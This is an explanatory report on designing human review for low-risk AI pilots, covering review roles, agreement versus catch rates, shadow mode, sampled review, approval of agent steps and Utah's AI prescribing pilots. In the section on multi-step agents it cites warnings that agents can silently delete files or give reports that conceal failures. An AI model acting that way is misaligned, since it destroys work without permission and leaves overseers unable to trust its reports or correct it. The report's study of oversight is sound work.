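# Human review of AI systems in low-risk pilots: design choices and limits

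## What is a low-risk AI pilot with human review?

A low-risk AI pilot with human review is a small, temporary use of an AI system on real work, where mistakes should do little harm and people check the system's output. Organisations run such pilots before deciding whether to use a system widely. Typical first uses are drafting letters, answering simple questions from the public and looking up guidance for staff. Most of the difficulty with the idea comes from the terms "low-risk" and "review", which people use to mean quite different things.

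### Pilots, tests, trials and rollouts

A pilot uses an AI system on real work, for a limited time and within a restricted scope, to inform a decision about wider use. The purpose matters most. In *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for "rigorous early evaluations" that finish before national rollout, while officials can still change the policy. He found that departments had also used it for schemes whose details ministers had already settled, and he thought a pilot was redundant in such cases. He also distinguished impact pilots, which measure whether a policy has its intended effect, from process pilots, which explore how best to deliver it. An AI pilot with human review usually needs elements of both, since managers want to know whether the output is good and whether staff have time to check it.

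Official usage can be looser. US federal agencies must list their AI uses as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a pilot as a use in "a limited test or pilot capacity", which does not require the pilot to lead to a decision.

In a laboratory test, unlike a pilot, the testers prepare the cases and nobody outside the test acts on the results. Testers can know the right answers in advance, but they only see the kinds of case they thought of. In a product trial, prospective users or buyers find out whether a product suits them. They may try it on real work, but they can decide to buy it without measuring its errors. A full rollout has no planned end, and the organisation has already decided to use the system, even if it continues to monitor it.

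These activities overlap in practice. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), by the UK government team behind the assistant, describes tests of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. The web pilot included 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, which is close to laboratory work. In a separate test inside the GOV.UK app, 641 people had access to the assistant for four weeks and asked it 2,670 questions.

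The calculations later in this report use a fictional example. Suppose a public agency receives 400 routine enquiries a day about matters such as which form to use, when an office opens or what to send with an application. An AI assistant drafts a reply to each one. A staff member reads the draft and approves, edits or rejects it, and no reply goes out without that approval. At the end of the pilot, managers will decide whether to extend the assistant to other work and whether staff still need to read every draft.

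A real example is the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and the department's own briefing packs to draft replies to public enquiries. Staff review every draft before sending it. The department receives about 1,000 such enquiries a month and expects the finished tool to deal with 80% of them and to cut drafting time from about 30 minutes to one. In the tool's public record from December 2025, officials list its phase as "Beta/Pilot" but also state that user testing has not started. The one-minute figure is therefore a forecast rather than a pilot result.

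### What makes a use low-risk

Calling a use of AI low-risk means judging that its worst plausible errors are minor, few and reversible. This judgement is about the use, so it cannot be inferred from the model's test scores or reputation.

A pilot's risk depends on how badly the worst plausible error would harm the person affected and whether anyone can undo that harm. The number of people affected also matters because software can repeat an error many times. A single outdated line in a briefing document can turn up in every reply on that topic. Speed of detection matters too, but is easier to overlook. Someone whom the agency sends to a dead link will probably write back the same day, whereas someone wrongly told that they cannot apply for a grant may never apply or complain.

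Slow detection also makes the other factors worse. Suppose one draft in twenty at the invented agency gives a wrong deadline, the reviewers do not notice, and twenty people a day receive the error. If a complaint reveals it on the first afternoon, staff send twenty corrections. If it lasts for twenty working days, they must send 400, and some will arrive too late to help because the real deadlines have passed.

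The same model can be low-risk in one task but not in another. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give the example of a customer-service chatbot. When a customer asks where to find a form, they think periodic oversight may be enough, since staff can easily redirect anyone who ends up on the wrong page. When the chatbot approves a reimbursement, they think a person may have to be involved in the decision itself. The risk of drafting letters also depends on the subject. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, uses its *Correspondence Drafting Tool* to produce first drafts of letters and emails, then puts them through several layers of review and approval. That seems reasonable, since an error in a letter about a prosecution can do much more harm than one in a letter about school meals.

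An AI use can be high-risk even if it is a pilot and a person reviews the output. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, instructs US agencies to treat a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Vought exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies and centrally tracks them, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable.

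Whether a particular pilot is low-risk can also be disputed. The Department for Education says of its drafting tool that "the risk is low", but the same entry lists two risks, that staff will rely too much on the drafts and that the model will invent facts. On over-reliance, the department says that the source material is already public and that staff can return to the manual process if the tool is unavailable. Neither point protects a parent whose letter misstates the admissions rules because a busy official approved a fluent draft. The safeguard against invented facts is stronger, because developers have restricted the model to the briefing packs and given it a stock reply for anything outside them. However, a model can still misinterpret a document it is given.

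People can also disagree about whether a pilot is low-risk because they count different harms. According to Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*, the department did not respond when asked whether the tool would lead to staff cuts. The department's entry lists two risks, and neither is job losses or poor tone. An accurate reply can still be the wrong thing to send to a frightened parent, and an agency that counts only factual errors will not record that problem.

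### Approving, monitoring and auditing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce a risk. "A human checks it" can describe at least three such jobs, which offer very different levels of protection.

In pre-release review, a person acting as approver must accept each output before it is released. Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, uses this kind of review. *Introducing Caddy*, by the tool's developers, explains that every answer goes first to a supervisor, and the adviser who asked the question then sees either an approved answer or the supervisor's comments.

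A monitor lets an AI system act without waiting for approval and steps in when something looks wrong. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can choose between approving and monitoring, and Anthropic has studied which they choose. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. An agent that needs approval stops when the reviewer is away, whereas a monitored agent keeps working, even if it is making errors.

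In retrospective review, an auditor checks outputs that have already taken effect. The GOV.UK Chat team did this when it scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from its web pilot. Audits often use sampled review, in which people check only a chosen share of the outputs. An auditor comes too late to help the person who got a bad answer, but can see patterns that no single case reveals. Gaube and colleagues treat this longer-term view as a separate category, "systemic" oversight, which uses data from days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm by changing the system or how people use it.

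*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list four requirements for an effective overseer, which are useful for comparing these jobs. They are, roughly, causal power (being able to change what happens), epistemic access (knowing enough to see that a change is needed), self-control (having the discipline to act on it) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Only the approver has causal power over the draft on the screen. The auditor may well have better epistemic access, with more time, the complaint file and a view of what happened next. An official with dozens of drafts to clear before five o'clock can stop any of them but may not have time to find out which to stop. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it creates an illusion of control.

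One person can hold more than one of these roles. A clerk at the invented agency does real-time oversight when approving drafts and systemic oversight when reporting a recurring fault to the developers.

### What approvals measure

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a model from psychology in which a person must decide from imperfect cues whether something is present. A reviewer is looking for errors. A draft is either wrong or correct, and the reviewer either rejects or accepts it, so there are four possible outcomes: an error caught, an error missed, a correct draft accepted and a correct draft rejected. An edit that repairs a mistake counts as a rejection of the original draft. Changes of tone are harder to classify, so an agency should decide how to count them before the pilot starts.

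The agreement rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers accept. The catch rate is the share of the AI's real errors that reviewers detect. The table shows both rates for 100 drafts from two invented assistants, one fairly accurate and the other poor.

| Outcome for 100 drafts | Accurate assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error caught | 6 | 6 |
| Error missed | 4 | 24 |
| Correct draft accepted | 84 | 64 |
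| Correct draft rejected | 6 | 6 |
| **Agreement rate** | **88%** | **88%** |
| **Catch rate** | **6 of 10 (60%)** | **6 of 30 (20%)** |

The agency's log would show 88 acceptances and 12 rejections in both columns. At 400 drafts a day, staff would send out 16 wrong replies with the accurate assistant and 96 with the poor one, but the agency couldn't tell from the log which assistant it has. Rechecking the rejected drafts would separate the real errors from the false alarms, but it would not reveal the errors that reviewers missed in the accepted drafts. To find those, somebody has to check accepted drafts independently, or place known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers stop.

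On the project page *Caddy*, the tool's developers report initial results from a randomised controlled trial in which 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. This agreement rate is good evidence that the tool saves supervisors from rewriting most answers, but it does not show how many of the answers in that 80% were wrong, or how many of the tool's wrong answers supervisors stopped.

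A reviewer's catch rate also varies. People tend to go along with an automated recommendation (automation bias), and they miss more errors after watching for long periods (the vigilance decrement) and after many uneventful reviews (habituation).

### Protection and evidence

Human review should stop bad outputs from reaching people during the pilot and produce evidence for the decision about wider use. These purposes can conflict, but often the same act serves both. For example, a clerk rejects a wrong draft and notes why, and the note goes into the evaluation.

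If a clerk fixes every faulty draft but nobody records the fixes, the public gets good replies and complaints stay low. Managers may then credit the assistant, even though they have measured the assistant and the clerk together. If they remove the clerk, they will be running an arrangement they didn't test in the pilot. Recording each fix solves this problem, but it takes time that the clerk could have spent reading the next draft.

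Fixing faults quickly also makes a pilot harder to evaluate. Developers should correct a bad instruction on the day they find it to protect the public, but each correction slightly changes the system, so results from before and after it come from different systems. HM Treasury recognises this problem in *Test and Learn* (2026), its guidance on small-scale testing of policies. It asks teams to agree their decision criteria before testing begins, document every change formally, and treat early good results with caution.

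Managers often justify a drafting assistant by the time it saves, but careful review uses up some of that time. A reviewer who stops more errors lowers the agreement rate and raises the average handling time, so the pilot looks worse on the two measures that are easiest to collect. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly rather than engaging with it critically.

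The people who commission a pilot may not want the evidence. Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, observed that policy-makers typically look for robust proof of success and are uncomfortable with the damaging conclusions that rigorous evaluation can also produce. Jowell had argued that a pilot which exposes a flawed policy should count as a success, and that the ministers and officials closest to a policy should consider keeping their distance from decisions about the pilot's methods and the release of its findings. Under that advice, the manager who bought the assistant at the invented agency would not also decide, after seeing the figures, how many missed errors are acceptable.

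## How does a pilot limit the harm an error can do, and where do the human checks go?

Reviewers miss some errors, so a pilot also needs limits that work when nobody notices a mistake. How many wrong outputs get out depends on three numbers:

*errors released before review = daily volume × error rate × days until review*

Suppose the invented agency lets its assistant send all 400 daily replies unread, 1% of them are wrong, and staff check them five working days later. By then, 400 × 1% × 5 = 20 wrong replies have gone out. If staff check after one day, only four have gone out. If the agency keeps the five-day delay but puts only 50 enquiries a day through the assistant, two or three have. With all 400 replies, a five-day delay and an error rate of 10%, the total is 200.

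The formula gives an average, but software faults tend to come in batches. The assistant might make almost no errors for a month, then get every reply about school transport wrong after somebody edits the source page. The formula also counts a wrong opening time and a wrongly refused grant as one error each, and it assumes that checkers recognise an error when they see it. If they don't, wrong replies keep going out until somebody complains.

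### Limits that work without a reviewer

A narrow task limits what the assistant can be wrong about, so the agency might confine it to forms, opening hours and enclosures. Developers can also narrow its sources. Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, searches only trusted material such as GOV.UK and the charity's own knowledge base, according to Stanford Law School. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from chosen documents and gives them to the model with the question. *Building Caddy* (2025), from SCVO, the umbrella body for Scottish charities, describes the method as cheap and fairly straightforward.

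Some enquiries within the task should still go to a person from the start. The agency might exclude complaints, appeals and disputed payments. It also needs hard stops, which are rules that move a case from the AI to a person. For example, someone might ask for a housing form and mention in the last line that bailiffs are coming on Thursday. A keyword rule would catch "bailiffs" but not "they're coming for the furniture". Exclusions are more dependable when they use facts the agency already holds, such as an open appeal on the person's file.

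Exclusions also block some ordinary questions. GOV.UK Chat does not answer questions outside published government guidance. In its web pilot, some suitable questions went unanswered because of how people had phrased them, so the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built the assistant, had it ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. The other 12% still need an answer from somewhere, and counting only the assistant's replies leaves out that work.

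A cap on volume limits how many people a fault can reach. GDS recruited 10,136 people for its web pilot and 641 for the later one in the GOV.UK app. A daily cap on replies is tighter than a cap on users, because a user cap doesn't limit how many questions each person asks. The web users asked just over two questions each and the app users about four, but a user cap would not stop them from asking many more.

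Permissions can limit harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly. If the assistant's account can't send email, the assistant can only produce drafts. An instruction not to send anything is much weaker, since the model may not follow it. Read-only access stops the assistant from altering records, but an assistant that can read every case file could still disclose information, for example by putting one person's address in a letter to another.

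A delay gives staff time to cancel an action before it takes effect. The agency could hold each reply for an hour, so that a clerk who notices at 11:20 that a reply drafted at 11:00 names last year's form can still stop it. The delay only helps if someone or something checks the reply during that hour.

Informed opt-in lets people decide whether to accept the risk and warns them to check the assistant's answers, though it doesn't make those answers more accurate. For the app release, GDS cut its introduction to three messages: what Chat is for, why users should double-check answers, and how the service uses their conversations. Opt-in means little if the alternative is a three-week wait for a person. Opt-in also changes who is in the pilot, since volunteers may be more confident with the software than everyone else. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft 365 Copilot,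 an AI assistant for office software, it gave about 70% of the places to volunteers and about 30% to randomly selected staff (*Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*).

Managers should write down before the pilot what would make them stop it. The agency might stop after a single reply wrongly tells an eligible person not to apply, or after ten smaller errors in a week. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with predefined stopping criteria where a language model's output directly influences what users do. Without such a rule, people who have spent months on the assistant have to decide after an error whether it is serious enough to stop the pilot, and a plausible fix will usually make stopping seem unnecessary. Applying the rule also requires someone to check the replies for errors.

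Stopping a pilot is only useful if the agency has something to go back to. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a pilot have a tested fallback, limited privileges and explicit human approval. The fallback needs testing because an agency that has moved the clerks who used to write replies to other jobs can't return to the old process at short notice. Rolling back the software also doesn't correct letters that people have already received, so the agency needs a record of which version wrote each reply and who got it.

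### Shadow mode

Organisations usually give an AI system more freedom in steps. Between steps there is a stage gate, a condition the pilot must meet before staff reduce their review. Utah has staged its AI prescribing pilots similarly. The table shows the usual order.

| Stage | Harm it prevents | What staff discover only later |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | All harm from the AI's output, because nobody uses it | How people behave once they see the output |
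| Pre-release review of everything | Errors that reviewers notice | Errors that reviewers miss |
| Retrospective review of everything | Further errors of a kind that staff have found and fixed | Every error, because it has already taken effect |
| Sampled review after release | Further errors of a kind that appears in the sample | Errors in the sample, after release; many others never |

In shadow mode, the AI works on live cases but nobody uses its output. Medical researchers also call this a silent trial. At the invented agency, clerks would keep writing replies themselves while the assistant drafted its own in the background, and someone would later compare the two. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, explains that they can reveal whether predictions are accurate, whether the necessary data is available, and whether predictions arrive in time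 to be useful. A test on old, tidied records can miss problems with data availability and timing.

Predictions are easy to check when the outcome becomes known without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model ran on 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital stored each prediction where clinicians could not see it, and the researchers compared it with how long the child actually stayed.

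Cancer is harder, because a missed tumour may not come to light for months or years. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system in shadow mode on 13,802 chest X-rays at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the team wanted to know which should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. They had only about two months of data and could not follow the patients for long, so they assumed that 1% of the X-rays showed a detectable cancer. They measured sensitivity (the share of cancers that the system flags) on a separate set of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer.

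With the researchers' preferred settings, the system flagged 95.9% of the confirmed cancers. They had left out cancers for which the original radiology report described no abnormality, because the system was meant to speed up the reading of visible abnormalities. The figure therefore does not show how the system would do on cancers that radiologists had overlooked. The researchers also estimated that 99.95% of the X-rays the system did not flag were free of detectable lung cancer. The 95.9% is more informative, even with its exclusions, because under their 1% assumption a system that flagged nothing would score 99% on the second measure.

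Shadow mode also can't show how people will use the output. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, built an AI tool that reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and shows green, yellow or red alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda ran it visibly for one group of clinicians and in shadow mode for the others, so that researchers could see which alerts the second group would have received. This is a good use of shadow mode because it gives a live pilot a comparison group. But staff who observed clinicians using the tool found that many had slow systems and weren't getting feedback in anything close to real time, which testing before deployment had not revealed. During an induction period, clinicians' comments also led the team to adjust the tool to reduce unnecessary alerts.

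Silent trials often leave such questions out, and many don't check the AI's answers thoroughly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer reported checking outputs against what had happened to patients in the clinic. The review also found relatively little about how people interacted with the systems, and there were no formal guidelines for such trials. The project's lead, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

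For routine letters, an agency might reasonably skip shadow mode, since it would have to pay clerks to write every reply and someone to assess the drafts. The advantage of shadow mode over later stages is that clerks write their replies without seeing the assistant's versions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Even a week of shadow mode would give the agency some independent replies to compare with the drafts.

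### Reviewing everything, before or after release

When reviewers check every output before release, an error they notice can only waste their time. Caddy's supervisors get an edit box and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Caddy* reports that generating, checking and returning an answer takes about four minutes in total, so the average check must take less than that.

An audience member at an SCVO event asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and whether the charity should spend the money on training instead. Stuart Pearson, who was presenting Caddy, said the supervisor was a crucial safeguard but that the team planned to automate responses that were consistently correct. That plan needs a carefully designed stage gate, because if "consistently correct" means only that supervisors have consistently pressed thumbs up, the team will be relying on an agreement rate.

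The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, sends clients a letter after a call to confirm the advice they were given. It tested an AI system that writes this letter from the call transcript and customer records. The trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) reports two pilots with 20 advisers each, who assessed 191 letters in the first and 370 in the second. Advisers answered four questions about each letter and then rated it green (fine to send), amber (fine after two or three minutes' editing) or red (not suitable even with a quick edit).

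| Adviser's answer | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Letter correctly repeats the advice | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Something is missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something should not be there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Wording may be inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No problem on any question | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The form is a strong part of this design. It separates wrong advice from clumsy wording, and its results show that the developers had reduced unwanted material but made no progress on omissions. The question about advice was also put to the person who had given the advice, who is better placed to answer than a clerk checking a stranger's letter.

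The ratings look more favourable than the answers. Advisers rated 48.1% of letters green and only 7.3% red. Yet even in the better pilot, 18.9% of letters did not repeat the advice correctly, so at least one letter in nine misstated the advice without being rated red. An adviser who remembers the call can often fix such a letter in two minutes, but a client who receives it uncorrected may pay the wrong debt first. Joseph (2026), writing for the trust in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, concludes that people must always review the letters. The trust's own slides are less definite. They call for "some level of human oversight" and leave two questions for the next steps, how much oversight is needed and "How good is good enough?" It would have been better to decide what was good enough before anyone saw the scores.

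In the business department's Copilot pilot, 1,000 staff had licences for three months from October 2024. The department wanted to understand use, time savings and satisfaction, among other things (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Participants reported small time savings, mainly on written work, but the evaluators found no evidence that these had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Participants also noticed made-up information in Copilot's output. Such user reports are useful, but unlike the debt charity's form, they don't provide an error rate for a known set of outputs.

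GDS relied on retrospective review for GOV.UK Chat, which made sense for a chatbot whose users expect an answer in seconds. Its staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from a web pilot in which people asked 23,838 questions, and in the app pilot they reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. They put accuracy at 76% in their earliest benchmark and 90% in the latest. The standard was strict, and answers marked "inaccurate" often covered only part of the question. Still, people who used earlier versions may have received worse answers than the 90% suggests.

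Sampled review is usually the last stage. If the agency read a random 5% of its 400 daily replies, it would read 20 a day. If 1% of replies were wrong, the sample would contain one wrong reply every five days on average, and about 20 wrong replies would have gone out in that time. Finding that one is worthwhile if staff then search the log for other replies with the same fault, because correcting it alone would help only one of the roughly 20 people who received a wrong reply.

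Pilots should sometimes go back a stage. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises hospitals to consider revalidating a system after changes to its model, prompts, knowledge sources or permissions. The agency might return to reading every draft for a few days after adopting a new model, even if the old one had passed every gate.

### How many reviewers a pilot needs

In a small pilot, reviewers can read every draft. If each draft takes three minutes, 400 drafts a day take 20 hours. With six productive hours per reviewer, the agency needs four people. At 4,000 drafts a day, the work takes 200 hours and the agency needs 34 people, before allowing for leave or sickness.

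If the volume rises to 4,000 drafts but the agency keeps its four reviewers, they still have only 24 hours between them. They can either read 480 drafts properly, which is 12% of the total, or spend about 22 seconds on each of the 4,000. The second option lets managers keep saying that a person approves every reply, but it changes what approval means, because in 22 seconds a reviewer can notice an odd tone but can't check a deadline against the briefing pack.

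Some of the best evidence on shorter review comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million US applications. The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. For a simple field such as compound tools, an examiner at grade 7 of the civil service pay scale gets 19.7 hours, and one at grade 14 gets 10.2. The economists followed the same examiners as they moved up and controlled for years of experience. As examiners' time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 13 to 28%.

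Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications as obvious, a judgement that is especially slow because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. An examiner who cannot give a reason to refuse a patent must grant it, so running out of time favours approval. It favours approval in much the same way when a clerk checks a draft and passes it unless they find something wrong.

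Senior examiners' higher grant rate seems to reflect approvals of lower-quality applications rather than greater skill at recognising good inventions. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners should not be getting better ones. *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman's written answers to the US Senate, describes a comparison with the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. Among inventions for which the applicant had also sought patents there, those that examiners had approved at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than those approved at grade 7. Wasserman calls this an imperfect benchmark.

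Examiners promoted to the highest grades also no longer need a colleague to check their decisions, which could explain part of the increase. Frakes and Wasserman point out that promotions at lower grades cut the time without changing this supervision. The study covers hours of expert work on patents, so the agency can't use it to estimate how many errors a clerk will miss in 22 seconds. But it gives good reason to expect more approvals when time is short, and to distrust a rising agreement rate in a pilot where the workload has also risen.

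Faster review may not even save much work. Wasserman also reported that doubling examination time was associated with 0.56 fewer rounds of correspondence per application, perhaps because hurried examiners make poor rejections that they have to revisit. Similarly, the agency's clerk might have to spend time on a second letter from someone who got a bad reply to the first.

### Choosing which cases to review

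When staff can't read every reply properly, someone has to choose which ones they check. The agency's four reviewers can read 480 of 4,000 replies a day. If 1% of the replies are wrong, that makes 40 a day, and a random selection of 480 will contain about five of them. Random selection is a poor way to stop errors, but it is the only one of the usual methods that gives a representative sample of all the replies. A larger sample gives more precise estimates.

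If the agency selects replies for review by stakes, reviewers read the ones where an error would do the most harm. The agency could send them every reply about eligibility, deadlines or money and release replies about opening hours without review. This is probably the best use of most of the reviewers' time. However, a sorting error can send a serious case out unread, and the agency learns nothing about the replies it has labelled minor.

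Reviewers can find more errors per hour if the assistant attaches a confidence score to each reply and they read those with the lowest scores. If the 480 lowest-scored replies contained 28 of the day's 40 errors, reviewers would see 28 errors a day instead of five. They would never see the other 12, which are in replies with higher scores, and the same kinds of error would get through the next day.

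Those 12 are confident errors. If a briefing document contains an old deadline, the assistant can copy it and report high confidence because the reply matches its source. They are also silent errors, because nothing in the output or the automatic checks shows a problem. A pilot that sends replies to human review only when confidence is low could therefore run for months with a good record in the reviewed cases while a fault persists in the rest.

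For this reason, some review has to stay random. Suppose the agency reviews the 400 least confident replies each day, plus 80 chosen at random from the other 3,600, which contain 14 errors. The random reviews will find about one confident error every three days, or six in a month of 20 working days. Reviewing 80 more low-confidence replies instead would stop more errors. But about 280 confident errors will have occurred in that month, and the six may be the agency's only clue to what caused them. Reviewers should not be able to tell which replies were chosen at random, in case they read them less carefully.

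Bramley and colleagues had to make a similar choice about which X-rays to prioritise, and they found that the returns from flagging more abnormalities diminished quickly. A list of 18 abnormalities flagged 10.8% of the ordinary X-rays and 90.8% of the confirmed cancers, while a list of 41 flagged 37.9% and 97.3%. The longer list therefore moved three and a half times as many ordinary X-rays up the queue to reduce the missed cancers from 118 to 35, out of 1,282. A group of clinicians settled on 32 abnormalities, which flagged 21.6% of ordinary X-rays and missed 53 cancers. In that design, a radiologist still reads unflagged X-rays in the normal queue, so a miss means a delay. At the agency, an unflagged reply would go straight to the public, which is a reason to flag replies for review much more readily.

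### Reviewing agents that take many steps

An AI agent uses a model to carry out several steps by itself, which makes it harder to decide what a person should approve. Suppose the agency lets an agent handle 400 changes of address a day. For each one, the agent finds the person's record, edits the address, sends a confirmation and closes the case.

If staff approve each action, they must make 1,600 approvals a day, most of them for harmless steps such as opening a record. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than 13 hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe the likely result as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click to let an agent continue stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The main advantage of approving each action is that staff can stop an error before it happens, but they can do this only if they still read the requests.

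Approving a plan is much quicker. Staff see one summary per case and can reject a bad approach before the agent starts. But the plan for every change of address looks the same, so staff who read "find the record and update it" can't tell that the agent will open the file of another person with the same name. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The agent may also depart from the plan when it meets something unexpected.

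When staff approve the result, they can see what the agent has produced. This suits work they can discard, such as a report, but it comes too late for a change of address, because the confirmation has already gone out. The result may also look fine even though the agent went wrong along the way. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can silently delete files or give reports that conceal failures, and they argue that reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch such errors.

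The agency would do better to let the agent read and prepare changes freely, then require approval just before it edits a record or sends a letter. The clerk would see the name, date of birth, old address and new address together, along with the person's original request. Each case would then need one careful approval, covering both the edit and the letter, instead of four hurried ones. Staff could check the harmless steps later by sampling the logs. Since nobody can predict everything a flexible agent might try, its account should have permission only for the actions on the agency's list.

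## How did Utah stage its AI prescribing pilots?

Utah is using stages like these for AI prescribing, where much more is at stake than with office letters. Around the start of 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for Utah patients with an AI system. A physician must approve every renewal at first, but the company's contract with the state could eventually allow physicians to check only 5–10% of them, after the fact. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health, which prescribes acne creams, have similar contracts.

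There is a reasonable case for trying AI prescription renewals. Mello (2026) notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, that many patients struggle to reach or afford a physician, and that clinicians aren't paid for renewing prescriptions by email. However, renewing a prescription also means deciding that the drug still suits the patient, and people disagree about how often that decision needs a physician.

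### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians prescribe, but it can set that rule aside for one company through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the agency regulating the field must sign the agreement along with the office. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's main aim is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

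Doctronic's contract is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), but the parties signed it in October 2025. In it, the licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI renew prescriptions or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company follows the contract. The division also agrees not to discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if the physician has no other role and never deals directly with the patient.

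The division has agreed not to enforce some of the licensing standards for responsible clinicians against the physician whose name is on the prescription. The AI office's FAQ describes these standards as "untouched", which may be true of the standards themselves.

The relief lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to 12 more. Either the company or the AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement covers only Utah's enforcement. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

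Patients keep all their legal remedies, so someone harmed by a renewal can still sue. The AI office also requires companies to carry insurance for malpractice claims involving the AI or set aside money to cover them. But Doctronic's terms of service initially included a clause, quoted in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that patients had a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, so a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

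The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about the pilot's renewals. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. This correction was important because a patient who read the clause might never have gone to court, even if a court would have rejected it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello had also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when its AI injures someone.

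### The three pilots and their gates

The table shows how each company is meant to move from pre-release review to sampled review.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Renew about 190 existing drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Issue first and repeat prescriptions for topical acne drugs |
| **Pre-release review** | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians reviewing every prescription |
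| **Retrospective review of every case** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| **Sampled review** | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| **Agreement needed to advance** | No figure in the contract | Over 98% before release, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

A Doctronic patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for more recent ones. It asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies and other drugs, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

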